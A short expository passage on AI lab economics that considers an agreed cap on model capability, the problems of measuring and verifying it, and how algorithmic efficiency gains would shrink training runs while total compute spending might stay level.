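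If labs agreed to limit the capability of their models, they would worry less about losing customers to a rival with a larger model and feel less pressure to overspend. But they would have to agree on how to measure capability and check one another's models, and a lab outside the agreement could overtake them.

The effect on budgets would depend on how often labs raised the limit. If the limit stayed fixed and methods kept improving threefold a year, a lab could reach it each year with a third of the training compute needed the year before. The largest runs would shrink, but labs could spend the savings on experiments or on serving customers, so their total spending on computing might not fall.
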